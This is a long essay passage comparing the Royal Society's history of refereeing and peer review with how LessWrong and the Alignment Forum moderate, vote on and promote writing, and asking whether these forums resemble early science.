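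The referees had more basic objections. Lubbock, Whewell's old partner, called the paper "nothing but nonsense, unfit even for reading before the Society". Baden Powell, a professor of geometry at Oxford, acknowledged Waterston's mathematical skill but found his explanation of pressure "very difficult to admit". The Society printed a short abstract and kept the manuscript, as its rules allowed. Waterston had not made a copy before sending it, and the Society would make him one only if he paid for it. A handwritten copy of his *On the physics of media* did reach the astronomer John Herschel in 1846. Herschel wrote a reply but could not send it, because his only address for Waterston was "London".

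Waterston died in 1883, and the paper stayed in the archive until 1891, when Lord Rayleigh, then the Society's secretary, found a mention of it in one of Waterston's later articles and looked it up. He published it in the *Transactions* the following year. In his introduction, quoted in the University of St Andrews' *Errors of the Royal Society*, he wrote that the failure to print it had probably held back the subject by "ten or fifteen years". Rudolf Clausius and James Clerk Maxwell took roughly that long to develop similar theories, so Rayleigh's estimate is reasonable if physicists would have taken up Waterston's theory as soon as they could read it in full.

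It is far from certain that they would have. Waterston presented some of his results at the British Association in 1851, circulated a twelve-page summary, and mentioned the theory in the *Philosophical Magazine*, a commercial journal with no referees. The physicist W. J. M. Rankine criticised it because he preferred a theory of whirling vortices. Hermann von Helmholtz summarised it in a German review, which may have influenced August Krönig's revival of the idea in 1856. Few others responded. When someone told Maxwell about the unpublished paper in 1876, he apparently took no interest. *Neglected Pioneers* describes how John Herapath, a self-taught schoolmaster, had submitted an earlier version of the theory to the Society in 1820. He then published it in a commercial journal, and most physicists ignored that too. An author could publish without referees fairly easily, but the *Transactions*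 would have given Waterston prestige and the space to set out his whole argument.

Waterston had an eminent fellow to vouch for him, and the referees' recorded objections were to his physics, so the case doesn't show that the Society rejected him for lacking credentials either. Bushell partly excuses the referees because many scientists still doubted that atoms existed. Brush thinks they were harsh, because by 1845 a substantial part of the scientific community accepted that heat and mechanical energy were related. But a careful reader could have accepted that relation and still doubted that gas molecules fly about freely. This is a fair defence of Powell, who said which assumption he doubted, but a weaker defence of Lubbock.

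A historian can also learn little from one famous mistake about how often referees were wrong. To estimate that, they would need to know how many worthless papers referees stopped and how many good ones nobody ever rescued. The Society had rejected a paper on annuities that Francis Baily submitted in 1811 to explain another man's method. In 1854, the mathematician Augustus De Morgan feared that other papers as valuable had "never found such a champion as Baily".

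Rayleigh advised unknown authors to establish themselves with modest, easily judged work before attempting anything more ambitious. This was probably sound advice for someone in Waterston's position, because experts with little time use an author's past work to decide how carefully to read the next paper. Bushell makes fun of the advice, and it is a poor principle for a journal that wants original work.

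### Paid careers, and the amateurs who remained

Whewell coined the word "scientist" in 1833, when most of the people it described still did science in their spare time or on private means. Scientific American's *Victorian-Era Citizen Science* describes a study of the tides he organised two years later. Dockyard officials, sailors and amateur observers at more than 650 stations on both sides of the Atlantic measured the water every fifteen minutes for the same two weeks in June. Many also tabulated and graphed their results. Whewell combined the data into maps, received a Royal Medal from the Royal Society, and called his helpers "subordinate labourers". In his view, a scientist explained observations and didn't merely collect them. Many of the volunteers had paid jobs, so their low place in his hierarchy came from the kind of work they did for him.

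Scientific salaries remained scarce for some time. De la Beche persuaded the government to pay for a geological survey in 1835. He depended on the job, so Murchison's criticism of his fieldwork threatened his living as well as his reputation. In the early 1850s the young biologist Thomas Huxley complained that a man of science could earn "great distinction, but not bread". He found a post at the government's School of Mines in 1854, only three years after Cambridge began to examine students in natural sciences. Research jobs grew much faster from the late nineteenth century, as new universities, state funding and industrial laboratories appeared. Murchison could know every important geologist in Britain, but universities and companies were now hiring from hundreds of strangers, and a degree gave them some evidence of an applicant's training.

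Amateurs' role in research shrank fastest in fields that required a laboratory or years of mathematical training. It stayed larger in astronomy and natural history, because professionals could not watch all of the sky and countryside, and a patient observer could do useful work with a modest telescope or a notebook. The British Astronomical Association, founded in 1890, organised amateurs to observe particular planets, meteors and variable stars. A few amateurs did far more than collect data. William Huggins had enough money to stop working at thirty, which few of Whewell's tide-watchers could have done. He sold his family's silk business, built an observatory at his London house, and showed in 1864 that some nebulae were made of gas. He had no university degree, but he was president of the Royal Society from 1900 to 1905.

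### From refereeing to "peer review"

By the 1890s the Society was receiving more papers than its officers could judge or it could comfortably afford to print. In 1896 its president, the surgeon Joseph Lister, announced that new specialist Sectional Committees would be the first to assess incoming papers. Only a selection would be read at meetings, to leave time for discussion. Referees were already told to look for cuts in text and illustrations, and from 1907 they also received an estimate of the printing costs. According to the University of St Andrews, the referees were not very good at controlling these costs.

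*Managing the Growth of Peer Review at the Royal Society Journals, 1865-1965* (Fyfe, Squazzoni and colleagues, 2019) analysed records of 6,665 manuscripts that the Society received over that century. In the late nineteenth century a paper typically went to two referees or to none. By about 1930 even a short paper normally went to one. The Society left only 10 per cent of the manuscripts unpublished, but getting published was harder than this figure suggests, because every manuscript first needed a fellow's support and secretaries often persuaded authors to withdraw weak papers before anyone had to reject them.

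Some professionals, including the chemist Henry Armstrong, thought refereeing was an anachronism. Armstrong complained in 1902 that Lister's reforms had added committees without removing the referees. Many leading journals did without referees. *Nature* and the *Philosophical Magazine* relied on their editors, as did the *Annalen der Physik*, which published Albert Einstein's 1905 papers. In 1936 Einstein withdrew a paper from the American *Physical Review* because the editor had shown it to a referee without his permission. The referee had found a serious error, which Einstein corrected before publishing elsewhere. Professional scientists worked for decades without routine refereeing. The practice now seems to separate their work from that of amateurs, but it came partly from a gentlemen's society trying to protect its reputation.

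After the Second World War, journals received more papers than their editors could handle. American federal spending on research rose twenty-five-fold between 1948 and 1953, according to Baldwin. In the 1950s, the editorial board of *Science* began sending papers to outside experts because its members were tired of refereeing hundreds themselves. The term "peer review" came from American medicine, where it described doctors assessing one another's work. By the mid-1960s people also used it for assessing grants at the National Institutes of Health, and in the 1970s it became the usual American name for refereeing at journals and funding bodies.

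The new name was useful in an argument over public money. In 1975 Congress held hearings on the National Science Foundation, which some legislators accused of funding frivolous research. One of them, John Conlan, wanted applicants and the public to see referees' full reports and names. The foundation replied that this would make referees less candid, and nearly all the scientists and public servants who testified defended review by colleagues as a crucial part of science. Baldwin argues that this helped scientists keep control of how the government's research money was spent. The witnesses may well have been sincere, but they also had a strong interest in persuading Congress.

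*Nature* made refereeing standard in 1973. Editors elsewhere were slower to accept the American view, and in 1989 *The Lancet*, a British medical journal, was still complaining that "far too much is being asked of peer review" in the United States. But it came to use more referees because its editors feared losing American authors and readers. By the 1990s few journals anywhere did without referees.

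## How LessWrong and the Alignment Forum admit, rank and promote writing

LessWrong moderators read every new user's first post or comment and must approve it before it appears, although the site does not send posts to referees. They judge the writing itself and whether its author seems to know how people on the site argue, without asking about degrees or jobs.

### The first submission

The *New User's Guide to LessWrong*, by the moderator Ruby, explains what moderators look for in a new user's first post. Authors should think in probabilities, be curious about where they might be wrong, and avoid arguing over definitions. The post should have a clear introduction, respond to arguments already made on LessWrong, and show some interest in the site's readers. Strength in one respect can make up for weakness in another. Moderators set a higher bar for posts about AI because so many newcomers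 want to write them.

The moderators look over about twenty posts and comments from newer users a day and have little time for each, so they may reject a 5,000-word essay simply because they can't find its point in the opening paragraphs. Similarly, one moderator couldn't tell from the first few paragraphs whether a newcomer's piece of fiction was any good, and had no time to read the rest. The guide says established users can get away with a "literary" opening, because people already know that they have good things to say.

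When moderators reject a submission, they usually tell the author why. *[New] Rejected Content Section*, which announced a public log of rejected posts and comments in 2023, lists standard reasons that include beginner-level writing about AI, muddled reasoning, and failure to address earlier discussion. Before the log existed, moderators could either approve a bad post and let users vote it down, which wasted readers' time, or block it without anyone else knowing. Now they display rejected submissions in the log without the author's username, so anyone can check their decisions. An author who disagrees can message the moderators or raise the matter in a monthly open thread.

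LessWrong keeps a public log of rejected submissions, which few journals do, but it is unclear how much outsiders use it to check moderators' decisions. One reader who looked through it found an article in Chinese, a video message to Eliezer Yudkowsky and an author who heard voices at night, and came away with more respect for the moderators. Many of the rejections were evidently easy. The worrying mistake would be a busy moderator misjudging a good essay, and a volunteer would have to read a great many bad essays to find one.

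### Why the moderators are strict

In April 2009, when LessWrong was about two months old, Yudkowsky argued in *Well-Kept Gardens Die By Pacifism* that good online communities mostly die because they refuse to defend themselves. In his account, people come to a forum for its good discussions. Then a fool joins and the discussions get slightly worse, or much worse if the fool posts a lot and is just articulate enough that others feel obliged to correct him. The regulars stay because they have already invested in the place, but it now attracts fewer people like them, so the decline continues. Yudkowsky thought academics were too quick to call exclusion censorship because they were used to universities, which had already kept most people out by charging thousands of dollars to enter.

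This is a good argument for some filter, and many dead forums fit the description. But it depends on moderators being able to recognise a fool, and someone with a correct idea that is new to the community may also post a lot and seem to need correcting.

The moderators became much stricter in 2023, when public interest in AI brought many new users. In *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*, the moderator Raemon announced that new users' comments would stay hidden until a moderator approved them, and that people would need karma, probably between 1 and 10 points, to vote. Raemon compared LessWrong to a university and a first post to an admissions essay. Raemon said that people whose essays on AI fell short should read for about sixteen hours, think about one specific question for about four, and then write up their thoughts. Raemon was "basically happy" to lose people who had confused views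 and wouldn't do this work.

Twenty hours is far less than a degree takes, and an amateur can fit it into weekends. But most of the introductory reading Raemon recommended was by the community's own writers, including Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. A professor of machine learning who had never read them could also fail the test, and might reasonably resent having to take it.

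According to *LW moderation* (2023), moderators used to approve almost anything that was earnest or reasonably well written, even if they thought it was bad, and often downvoted it themselves. The post treats moderation as a classification task, in which moderators accept or reject each submission. Unless they become more accurate, raising the bar to keep out more bad posts also keeps out more good ones. The author concluded that the right bar depends on how many new people are arriving. This is a sensible way to manage a forum, but it means moderators might accept an essay in a quiet month that they would reject in a busy one.

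### How much a vote counts

If the moderators approve the essay, readers can vote on it. They click once for a normal vote, or click and hold for a strong one. LessWrong's *Vote Strength* gives the number of points that each vote adds or subtracts. A normal vote is worth 1 point, or 2 if the voter has at least 1,000 karma. The value of a strong vote rises with the voter's karma:

| Voter's karma (at least) | Strong vote | Voter's karma (at least) | Strong vote |
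|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 | 2 | 25,000 | 10 |
| 100 | 3 | 50,000 | 11 |
| 250 | 4 | 75,000 | 12 |
| 500 | 5 | 100,000 | 13 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 175,000 | 14 |
| 2,500 | 7 | 250,000 | 15 |
| 5,000 | 8 | 500,000 | 16 |

The site automatically gives each post a strong upvote from its author, so a newcomer's essay starts with 1 point. If 25 other fairly new users each give it a regular upvote, its score rises to 26. If three long-standing users, each with 25,000 karma, then give it strong downvotes, they subtract a total of 30 points and its score falls to −4, although 26 people, including the author, voted for it and three voted against it.

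The result depends on who uses strong votes. If the three long-standing users had cast normal votes, they would have subtracted 6 points and left the essay at 20. If the 25 newer users had at least 10 karma each and had all voted strongly, they would have added 50 points and easily outweighed the three. Vote weight also rises slowly with karma. A user with 25,000 karma has 2,500 times as much as a user with 10, but their strong vote counts only five times as much.

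One user recalls that LessWrong weighted votes partly to keep a wave of new members from swamping the site and its culture. In the example, the weighting would have this effect whether the 25 newcomers were confused about the essay or had noticed something the regulars had missed.

The site's etiquette discourages people from using strong votes all the time. One user who checked six weeks of his own voting had used them on fewer than 2 per cent of comments and between 5 and 25 per cent of posts, though he often used them in arguments about the community's norms. He is only one person, but it seems plausible that people tend to use strong votes when they are most invested in a dispute.

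Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote in *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)* in August 2025 that fewer people vote at each deeper level of a long comment exchange. In the threads he was discussing, nearly all the votes after about three levels came from moderators and a very small group of highly active users, most of them with very strong votes. Votes are anonymous, even to administrators unless they are investigating abuse, so an author whose replies keep losing points may conclude that LessWrong as a whole disagrees when only a few people are voting.

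Habryka was not a neutral observer of these threads, since he was justifying a three-year ban on Said Achmiz, a prolific critic whose comments he had spent hundreds of hours arguing about. But he was also admitting a fault in a system he was responsible for, and he said he didn't know how to fix it. Users still disagree about the ban. In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”* (2026), Zack M. Davis calls Achmiz the wisest person he knows, because Achmiz is unusually good at noticing what he doesn't understand.

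### Limits on posting

Votes also affect how often people can write. *Automatic Rate Limiting on LessWrong* gives the rules as they stood in January 2025. A user with less than 5 karma can write three comments a day and two posts a week, and one whose total is −1 or lower can write one comment a day and one post every two weeks. These limits include comments on one's own posts, so the person who wrote the essay that ended at −4 would now be able to defend it in only one comment a day.

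Harsher limits depend on the votes other people have cast on a user's last twenty posts and comments. For example, a user can publish only one post every four weeks if their score from those votes falls to −60, at least five people have downvoted their recent work, and their total karma is negative. The requirement for several downvoters is supposed to stop one angry person from silencing another. Moderators use these limits where they would once have considered a temporary ban.

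A user whom the system had restricted replied that it didn't work. He wrote that one or two strong downvotes from the other person in an argument could be enough to trigger a restriction, and sarcastically advised people never to answer a dumb comment on their posts when they could strong-downvote it instead. The moderator who had designed the limits largely agreed, explaining that frequent commenters collect a few downvoters even if most people like their comments, and one more strong downvote can then push them over the threshold. The moderator thought the system probably shouldn't have restricted this user, who soon found that he was no longer restricted. Another user had to wait a week to post his own complaint. Habryka replied that no single voter had been responsible, but he thought such a harsh limit after a single exchange was "quite bad".

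### Whether votes favour insiders

People often complain that LessWrong users downvote them for disagreeing with the site's consensus. The moderator who designed the limits replied that high-quality posts do well whether or not they agree with it, and that the contrarian ones often do best. Low-quality posts, in the moderator's account, usually get a few upvotes if they agree with the consensus and a few downvotes if they don't. The moderator thought most people who complain had argued badly or had repeated old points without dealing with the standard replies.

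Even on this answer, the complaint is partly right. Of two weak posts that differ only in which side they take, the one that agrees with the regulars tends to score higher. This matters a lot to newcomers, whose first posts are likely to be weak and who start with almost no karma to lose.

The moderator's two examples of successful criticism both came from people with established reputations. Holden Karnofsky, who had co-founded a well-known charity evaluator, wrote a critique of Yudkowsky's institute that was the site's most upvoted post for a long time. Christiano, already a leading alignment researcher, wrote a list of his agreements and disagreements with Yudkowsky. These posts show that LessWrong's readers can reward a serious attack on the site's founder, but readers had reasons to take both writers seriously before they started reading.

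House style may be a bigger obstacle than disagreement. Moderators sometimes turn away essays copied from personal blogs because the style is very different and the author doesn't respond to anyone on the site. The user who complained about strong downvotes also thought that people vote down true statements they haven't heard before. LessWrong has tried to separate agreement from quality by giving comments two scores, one for whether readers want to see more like them and one for whether readers agree. The agreement score doesn't count towards the limits, though readers who see that others disagree with a comment may still be more likely to downvote it.

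Conventions such as stating a probability and saying what would change one's mind help readers assess a claim more quickly. But an author can learn them without having anything useful to say, and an expert from another field may write differently.

### The front page and the yearly review

Moderators decide whether a post goes on the front page or stays on its author's personal blog within the site. The front page favours posts that are newer and have higher scores. As a commenter on the *New User's Guide to LessWrong* pointed out, the default settings also favour posts about rationality and "world modeling", although most posts are now about AI. A newcomer's essay about AI would therefore face the most competition and get no help from these settings.

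Moderators keep a few posts visible for longer by "curating" them, which means recommending them to the whole site, or by putting older posts in a spotlight at the top of the page. One new member commented on a spotlighted post, thinking it was new, and then noticed it was four years old. Other users told him that commenting on old posts was welcome, though such comments often go unseen.

Once a year, LessWrong users nominate posts from an earlier year, review them and vote on them again. LessWrong published the results for 2023 in February 2025, when the posts were thirteen to twenty-five months old. By then, voters could know whether other people had used an idea or whether a prediction had failed. *Review AI Alignment posts* invited researchers who wanted something closer to peer review in alignment to take part in the review of posts from 2021. Its author called the review a possible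 "test bed and bandaid" for a better process, and admitted not having had time to build one.

Holding these votes a year later reduces the influence of fashion, though that doesn't show that they catch errors. The delay helps less with posts that everyone ignored the first time. Lord Rayleigh had to search an archive to rescue Waterston's paper, and an overlooked forum post likewise needs at least one person to remember it.

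### Promotion to the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum, which the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates to October 2018, adds a second layer of selection for posts about alignment. According to its 2021 guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, about 50 to 100 members could post without review and promote anyone else's post or comment from LessWrong. The power to promote is the main reason professional work on alignment isn't enough for membership. The administrators expected to offer membership only after several existing members were excited by someone's writing.

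A newcomer's essay about alignment can reach the Alignment Forum without its author becoming a member if a member or administrator reads it on LessWrong and promotes it. An administrator said in 2021 that a few members did almost all of the promoting. One member had occasionally promoted comments but never another person's post, and was surprised to learn that promoting was supposed to be part of the role.

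In *How does one get invited to the Alignment Forum*, an administrator told a new member that people usually joined in one of three ways. They wrote comments on LessWrong that members promoted, did good alignment work under a name the administrator recognised, or attended an event whose participants the administrators thought should get membership. The administrator had also just approved three or four people from a pile of old applications. An unknown person can use the first way from anywhere, but the other two are much easier for someone who already knows people in the field.

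### The membership dispute of 2021

In August 2020 a doctoral student working on interpretable machine learning began a long review of research in the field, and Owen Shen, an Alignment Forum member, later joined him. The student applied for membership of the Forum twice that year and once more before they published the review the following April, but he never got a reply. Shen knew one of the moderators and asked on his behalf, and the student only then learned that people usually became members by posting on LessWrong first.

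Shen published the review from his own account and answered the comments, because his co-author could not. When Shen asked whether the review had changed anything, a moderator said that it had not and that nobody was in charge of promoting people to membership. The student then published *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*.

He was willing to accept a high standard, but objected that outsiders couldn't tell what it was and that he had got answers only through a friend. He warned the administrators against giving the impression of "an old boys' club". He also thought it strange to send researchers to a forum about rationality before they could discuss AI safety, and expected academics who heard about this to take the field less seriously. He thought it had been easier to get one of his safety papers into an AI conference than to get the review onto the Alignment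 Forum.

An administrator apologised and explained what had gone wrong. The site accepted almost no applications. The administrators chose whom to invite, and used the application form only to inform those choices. A software bug had stopped the student from answering comments. Shen should have used the site's chat button, which usually got an answer within a day, but he had contacted a moderator through Facebook Messenger, and the moderator had treated the request as casual conversation. Shen later said that he had forgotten the button existed.

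The administrator also defended the closed membership. Before setting up the forum, the administrators asked researchers what they wanted, and almost all said they wouldn't take part in an open one because the discussion on open forums was so poor. Anyone could still comment through LessWrong, and a good comment would usually reach the Alignment Forum within a day. The administrator thought this was much easier than commenting on a journal article, and that being a member was closer to being an editor than an author.

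The administrator was right about commenting, since most journals give readers no quick way to respond to a paper. The student had the stronger argument about submissions, because anyone can send a paper to a conference and expect a decision, while he had sent three applications and heard nothing. The researchers' preference is good evidence of what the forum needed to attract them, but it doesn't show that the administrators were choosing the right people. The administrator said the team had considered the student's record and decided that he didn't meet the bar, but admitted that they might have had a blind spot about interpretability because they hadn't followed its literature closely.

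The complaint had some effect, and from August 2021 non-members could submit work directly to the Alignment Forum. The administrators promised a decision within three days and at least one sentence of explanation for any rejection. The submission appears on LessWrong in the meantime, so the author can get comments even if it is rejected. Membership remained as selective as before.

It didn't end the complaints either. *Issue with AI alignment* (2023) describes its author trying the chat button, private messages to a moderator, an email to the team and finally a comment in an open thread, and calls the result gatekeeping. The moderators may have had good reasons to stop replying, and they warned in draft guidance that year that they would not answer every message. An author who gets no answer can't tell whether the moderators had a good reason or were too busy to read the message.

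### Which gates are open

LessWrong is most open at entry. A newcomer needs no degree, sponsor or fee, and can try again after a rejection. Publication is also fairly open, because later posts don't need approval in advance, although moderators monitor the first few and new authors with negative scores have to post less often. LessWrong asks all authors, including established users, to mark text written by an LLM.

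Access to readers' attention is much more restricted. Moderators choose which posts to curate, and votes count for more when they come from people whose own writing earlier voters liked. Unlike inherited rank, outsiders can earn this voting power by writing well for long enough, but existing members decide what counts as writing well.

Each post carries a date and its author's name or pseudonym, so even an unknown writer can prove that they had an idea first. But moderators don't consistently require writers to acknowledge other people's ideas. They may turn away a newcomer who ignores earlier discussion on LessWrong, but their published reasons for rejection don't mention ignoring the academic literature. This makes it easier for LessWrong writers to rediscover academic work without noticing. Language-processing researchers have made the same complaint about newcomers to interpretability.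 Neither forum's rules cover funding, which comes mostly from foundations and companies.

The Alignment Forum restricts membership and is selective about what it publishes. Still, anyone can read it, and occasional contribution is fairly easy because a LessWrong post can reach the forum on its merits. The student lacked only the right to contribute there without someone else's approval and to decide which other people's work the forum's readers would see.

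## How far the rationalist forums resemble early science

People who defend research outside universities often appeal to history. In *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*, Scott Alexander answered critics who thought rationalists were repeating the mistakes of earlier movements that trusted reason too much. He granted that some of the criticism fitted Marx and the Soviets, the architect Le Corbusier and the early days of his own community, but pointed out that he had reviewed books about how those people went wrong. The economist and blogger Noah Smith replied that the history also included successes, such as the Royal Society, the Scottish Enlightenment and the Meirokusha, a society of Japanese intellectuals from the 1870s.

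In a follow-up, *Can rationalist communities still change the world?* (2017), Smith argues that a small community of this kind, which he describes as "groups of smart generalists debating and trying to figure things out", can still change the world. His claim is about generalists rather than amateurs, and his twentieth-century examples are the physicists and mathematicians around Albert Einstein and John von Neumann, and the Chicago School of economics, most of whom were professors. The contemporary community he praises is the economics bloggers, several of whom had also held posts at leading universities. One reader complained that Smith gave LessWrong far too much credit by grouping it with the Royal Society, but Smith had not said that they were equals.

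Writing about amateurs in Experimental History, Adam Mastroianni predicts that the last few decades, in which professionals almost entirely displaced part-time scientists, will turn out to be "a blip in history". He thinks academic careers have become too competitive to last in their present form, and that anyone with a laptop now has better tools than Galileo had and free access to almost every paper.

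A defence of LessWrong based on these histories assumes that people without credentials did early science, that they succeeded, that open entry helped them succeed, and that the forums resemble early science in the ways that helped.

### Who the early scientists were

William Gilbert, who made the study of magnetism experimental, did his experiments in his spare time. He was one of Elizabeth I's physicians and, according to The New York Review of Books, became president of the Royal College of Physicians in 1600, the year his book on magnetism came out. Nobody had credentials in magnetism then, but his medical credentials were about the best in England.

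Many of the usual examples of scientific outsiders had professional training or academic posts. Galileo was a professor of mathematics at Padua when he first saw Jupiter's moons, and Isaac Newton held a chair at Cambridge for most of his scientific career. Mastroianni mentions that Marie Curie worked in a shed and that Rita Levi-Montalcini studied chicken embryos in her bedroom. Curie already had two degrees from the Sorbonne, and Levi-Montalcini was a qualified doctor whom Italy's racial laws had shut out of the universities. His examples of people who were wrongly ignored are Ignaz Semmelweis, a hospital physician who told doctors to wash their hands, and Alfred Wegener, a meteorologist with a doctorate in astronomy who proposed that the continents had once been joined.

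Leeuwenhoek and the artisan botanists lacked an education in science, but most of the famous early scientists had trained in their subject or a neighbouring one. Their success is good evidence that a well-educated person can contribute to a field that has no degrees of its own, but much weaker evidence that someone without training can contribute to a field that has them.

### Counting only the successes

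Smith observes that the success of early science is easier to see now than it was then, and that the Royal Society probably looked to its contemporaries like "a bunch of eccentric tinkerers and nerds". He uses this to explain why recent communities seem less impressive. But the same argument applies equally to any obscure group, including those whose ideas have little merit. British phrenologists of the 1820s, who thought that the shape of a skull revealed its owner's character, also had societies, a journal, lively debates and many members without university posts.

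LessWrong is seventeen years old in 2026. When the Royal Society was that old, its fellows had already produced work that outsiders could recognise. Boyle had published his law relating the pressure and volume of air, Hooke had published *Micrographia*, and Newton had shown that white light is a mixture of colours.

Leverage Research, a non-profit that works outside the universities, has made the most deliberate attempt to learn from these successes. Its researchers propose that "early stage science" differs from mature science, in which large groups share a theory and trust their instruments. Researchers in a new field have no accepted theory, build crude instruments that are hard to share, disagree about almost everything, and sometimes make progress using theories that turn out to be false.

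One of Leverage's cases is the invention of the battery. Luigi Galvani found that dissected frogs' legs twitched when he hung them on iron hooks and touched them with another metal, and he concluded that the frogs produced electricity. Alessandro Volta suspected that the metals produced it. His instruments could not detect so weak a current, but he knew that electricity could cause a bitter taste, so he put pairs of metals on either side of his tongue. Some pairs produced the taste without a frog. He later stacked zinc and copper with brine-soaked cloth between them and got a steady current. Galvani was wrong about the source of the electricity, but he had found the effect that Volta explained.

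Leverage's researchers choose their cases by tracing sciences that work well today back to their first discoveries. They say they want only successes, because it is hard to tell whether early research was any good unless a field grew out of it. This is a reasonable way to find hypotheses, but it can't show how often a method works. Suppose that all twenty founders of successful sciences used homemade instruments and had no accepted theory. If another 980 people worked in the same way without founding a successful science, the approach succeeded 2 per cent of the time. To learn how the twenty differed from the rest, Leverage would have to study some of the 980 as well.

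Leverage also has an interest in the answer, because it hopes to use what it learns to help researchers in new or stagnating fields, and an argument for patience with crude instruments and false theories also supports that work. Its own examples don't support the case for amateur research. Galvani taught anatomy at Bologna, Volta was a professor of physics at Pavia, and Joseph Black, who discovered carbon dioxide, began that work for his medical degree at Edinburgh. Antoine Lavoisier is the closest to an amateur, since he had trained in law and lived partly on the profits of collecting taxes.

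If, as Mastroianni thinks, bad work does little harm, then the forgotten failures don't matter. This is a good argument against banning amateurs, but it doesn't help a reader with limited time decide whether a particular unknown author is worth reading.

### Whether open entry helped

The early Royal Society was hardly open by modern standards. It had few fellows, and almost all of them had the same classical education. A reader of Smith's post pointed to the economic historian Joel Mokyr's account of the Republic of Letters, the network of scholars who corresponded across Europe. In the reader's summary, it had about 1,200 members in the middle of the seventeenth century and at most 12,000 a century later. Most of them worked outside the universities, which protected established knowledge. They competed for patrons and reputation among their peers.

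On this account, the network succeeded because its members shared their findings widely and judged one another's work. A network with very few members could do both. A scholar in Florence could read about an experiment in London without anyone there having to admit him.

Still, the gentlemen were arguably more varied than they looked, because they weren't all competing for the same jobs and journals. A man with his own money could spend ten years on a question that no department would have hired him to study. I think this is the best argument for the historical model, though gentlemen did care what others thought. Newton, for example, spent years fighting Leibniz over who had invented calculus.

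LessWrong is more open than the Royal Society was, and it lets people hide their name, sex and nationality. Its members are still alike in some ways, since many work in computing. If open entry is good for research, LessWrong has improved on the Society. But its defenders can't cite the Society's achievements as proof of what open entry can do, because the Society was less open.

### Whether the easy discoveries have gone

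In 1665 a clever person could learn in a few months most of what anyone knew about air. Hooke could do original work on optics, gases and fossils because each subject was still small. A newcomer to physics today needs years of study to find out which questions are still open, and others will already have tried most of the ideas they have along the way.

Mastroianni firmly rejects this. He argues that someone who starts with a thing they don't understand will soon reach something that nobody understands. He also thinks that professionals neglect simple methods because they want to impress colleagues and win large grants, which leaves questions that are cheap to study for everyone else. In one of his own studies, for example, people reported when they had wanted a conversation to end. His argument seems right for parts of psychology, where a good question and a few hundred volunteers can be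 enough, but it is less convincing for particle physics.

Smith doesn't know whether science has become too hard for generalists, but he notes that the biggest breakthroughs usually created fields where few people had worked before, such as physics in the 1600s and computer science in the twentieth century. On this view, easy discoveries reappear whenever a new field opens, though nobody can be sure that another one will.

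Early discoveries may also look easy only because we know the answers. Leverage's researchers describe how hard it was to use Galileo's telescope. It magnified about twenty times, had no steady mount, and had a narrow field of view; that of a cheap modern telescope is 34 times as wide. When Galileo demonstrated it to learned men in Bologna in 1610, they remained sceptical, and Leverage's researchers think their reasons were understandable.

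Alignment was a new field in the 2000s, so Smith's reply applies to it better than to most subjects, but new fields become crowded. In his 2021 guide, *How To Get Into Independent Research On Alignment/Agency*, the independent researcher John Wentworth quoted a colleague's warning that most people who look for an untried direction choose the obvious one that everybody has tried. Wentworth advised bringing in knowledge that others lacked, as he had done with systems biology, economics and statistical mechanics. This is sensible advice, but only people who have already studied another subject in depth can follow it.

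### Instruments and arguments

Boyle's critics could dispute what he inferred from the falling mercury, but they had to explain why it fell. Forum writers have often had no such observation to explain, only each other's arguments. In 2021 Wentworth described alignment as largely a problem that "hasn't happened yet", involving technology that didn't yet exist.

Early instruments didn't settle arguments quickly either. In 1643 Antonius Rheita announced that he had found new moons around Jupiter and Saturn. When other astronomers couldn't see them, Rheita answered that only his new telescope was powerful enough. Makers built every telescope by hand, so nobody could refute him by failing to see the moons through a different one. The dispute lasted until 1647, when Johannes Hevelius, who claimed to have a still better telescope, persuaded other astronomers that the moons were fixed stars behind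 the planets. Better instruments eventually corrected Rheita's mistake, but they can't settle a disagreement about a machine that nobody has built.

This difference has become smaller, because alignment researchers now have capable AI systems to experiment on. Of the 126 people offered a place on the MATS training programme for summer 2026, 107 had applied to the track for experimental work and only 36 to the theory track, with some applying to both, according to MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026). Researchers can now test many claims about how models behave, but they need computing power, which someone has to pay for, as natural philosophers once needed an air pump.

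### Is alignment "pre-paradigmatic"?

Many alignment researchers call their field pre-paradigmatic, a term that comes from Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn used "paradigm" for the achievements that a scientific community takes as its model, together with the problems and methods that come with them. Before a field has a paradigm, its members can't take any common ground for granted. In a passage that Wentworth quotes, Kuhn says that every writer on optics before Newton "felt forced to build his field anew from its foundations". These writers addressed much of their work to rival schools.

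Wentworth thinks independent researchers are well suited to a field where nobody has found the right way to frame the problem, because people who aren't committed to a senior researcher's programme are especially useful there. They also have to explain a lot, because their readers don't share their assumptions, and he recommends LessWrong as a place to do it.

*Pre-paradigmatic*, from Alex Altair's small research group Dovetail, uses the word a little differently, to mean that researchers have no agreed concepts, theories or methods but broadly agree on which phenomena and problems they are trying to understand. This claim is weaker and probably more accurate. Researchers can agree, for example, that AI systems deceiving their users is a problem while disagreeing completely about how to study it.

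Refereeing is difficult in a pre-paradigmatic field because referees have no accepted methods, of the kind a mature field has, to check a paper against. They are likely to apply the standards of their own school instead, and may reject the approach that everyone will later adopt. This is a good reason to let people publish work before anyone has judged it.

The forums' resemblance to early science isn't a reason to trust what they publish. Without shared standards, readers and forum voters are no better placed than referees to judge the quality of a work. They may judge it by the author's reputation, or by whether the author belongs to their own school. The lack of shared standards therefore counts against karma as a measure of quality about as much as it counts against peer review.

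Kuhn thought that a paradigm wins by solving a few problems that people in the field already consider pressing, so a field doesn't acquire one just because its members explain themselves at length. This suggests that an outsider should find out what several rival groups want solved and solve some of it. Calling a field "pre-paradigmatic" also assumes that a paradigm is coming, but astrologers disagreed about their methods for centuries and never got one.

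The people who use the label often benefit from it. Wentworth was recruiting people to work as he did, and Dovetail's research consists largely of looking for better definitions. The label also fits some parts of alignment better than others. An overview of MATS's selection data (MATS, 2026) found that mentors who study the insides of neural networks gave a lot of weight to mathematics, while those who work on controlling untrustworthy models cared more about software engineering and soft skills. Alignment therefore looks more like several small fields, each with its own methods, than a single field without any.

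### From private incomes to grants

Seventeenth-century writers valued what the LessWrong summary of *A Social History of Truth* calls "free action", or not being coerced by one's circumstances. Boyle had it because he was rich, so he could study air for as long as he liked without depending on anyone else for funding.

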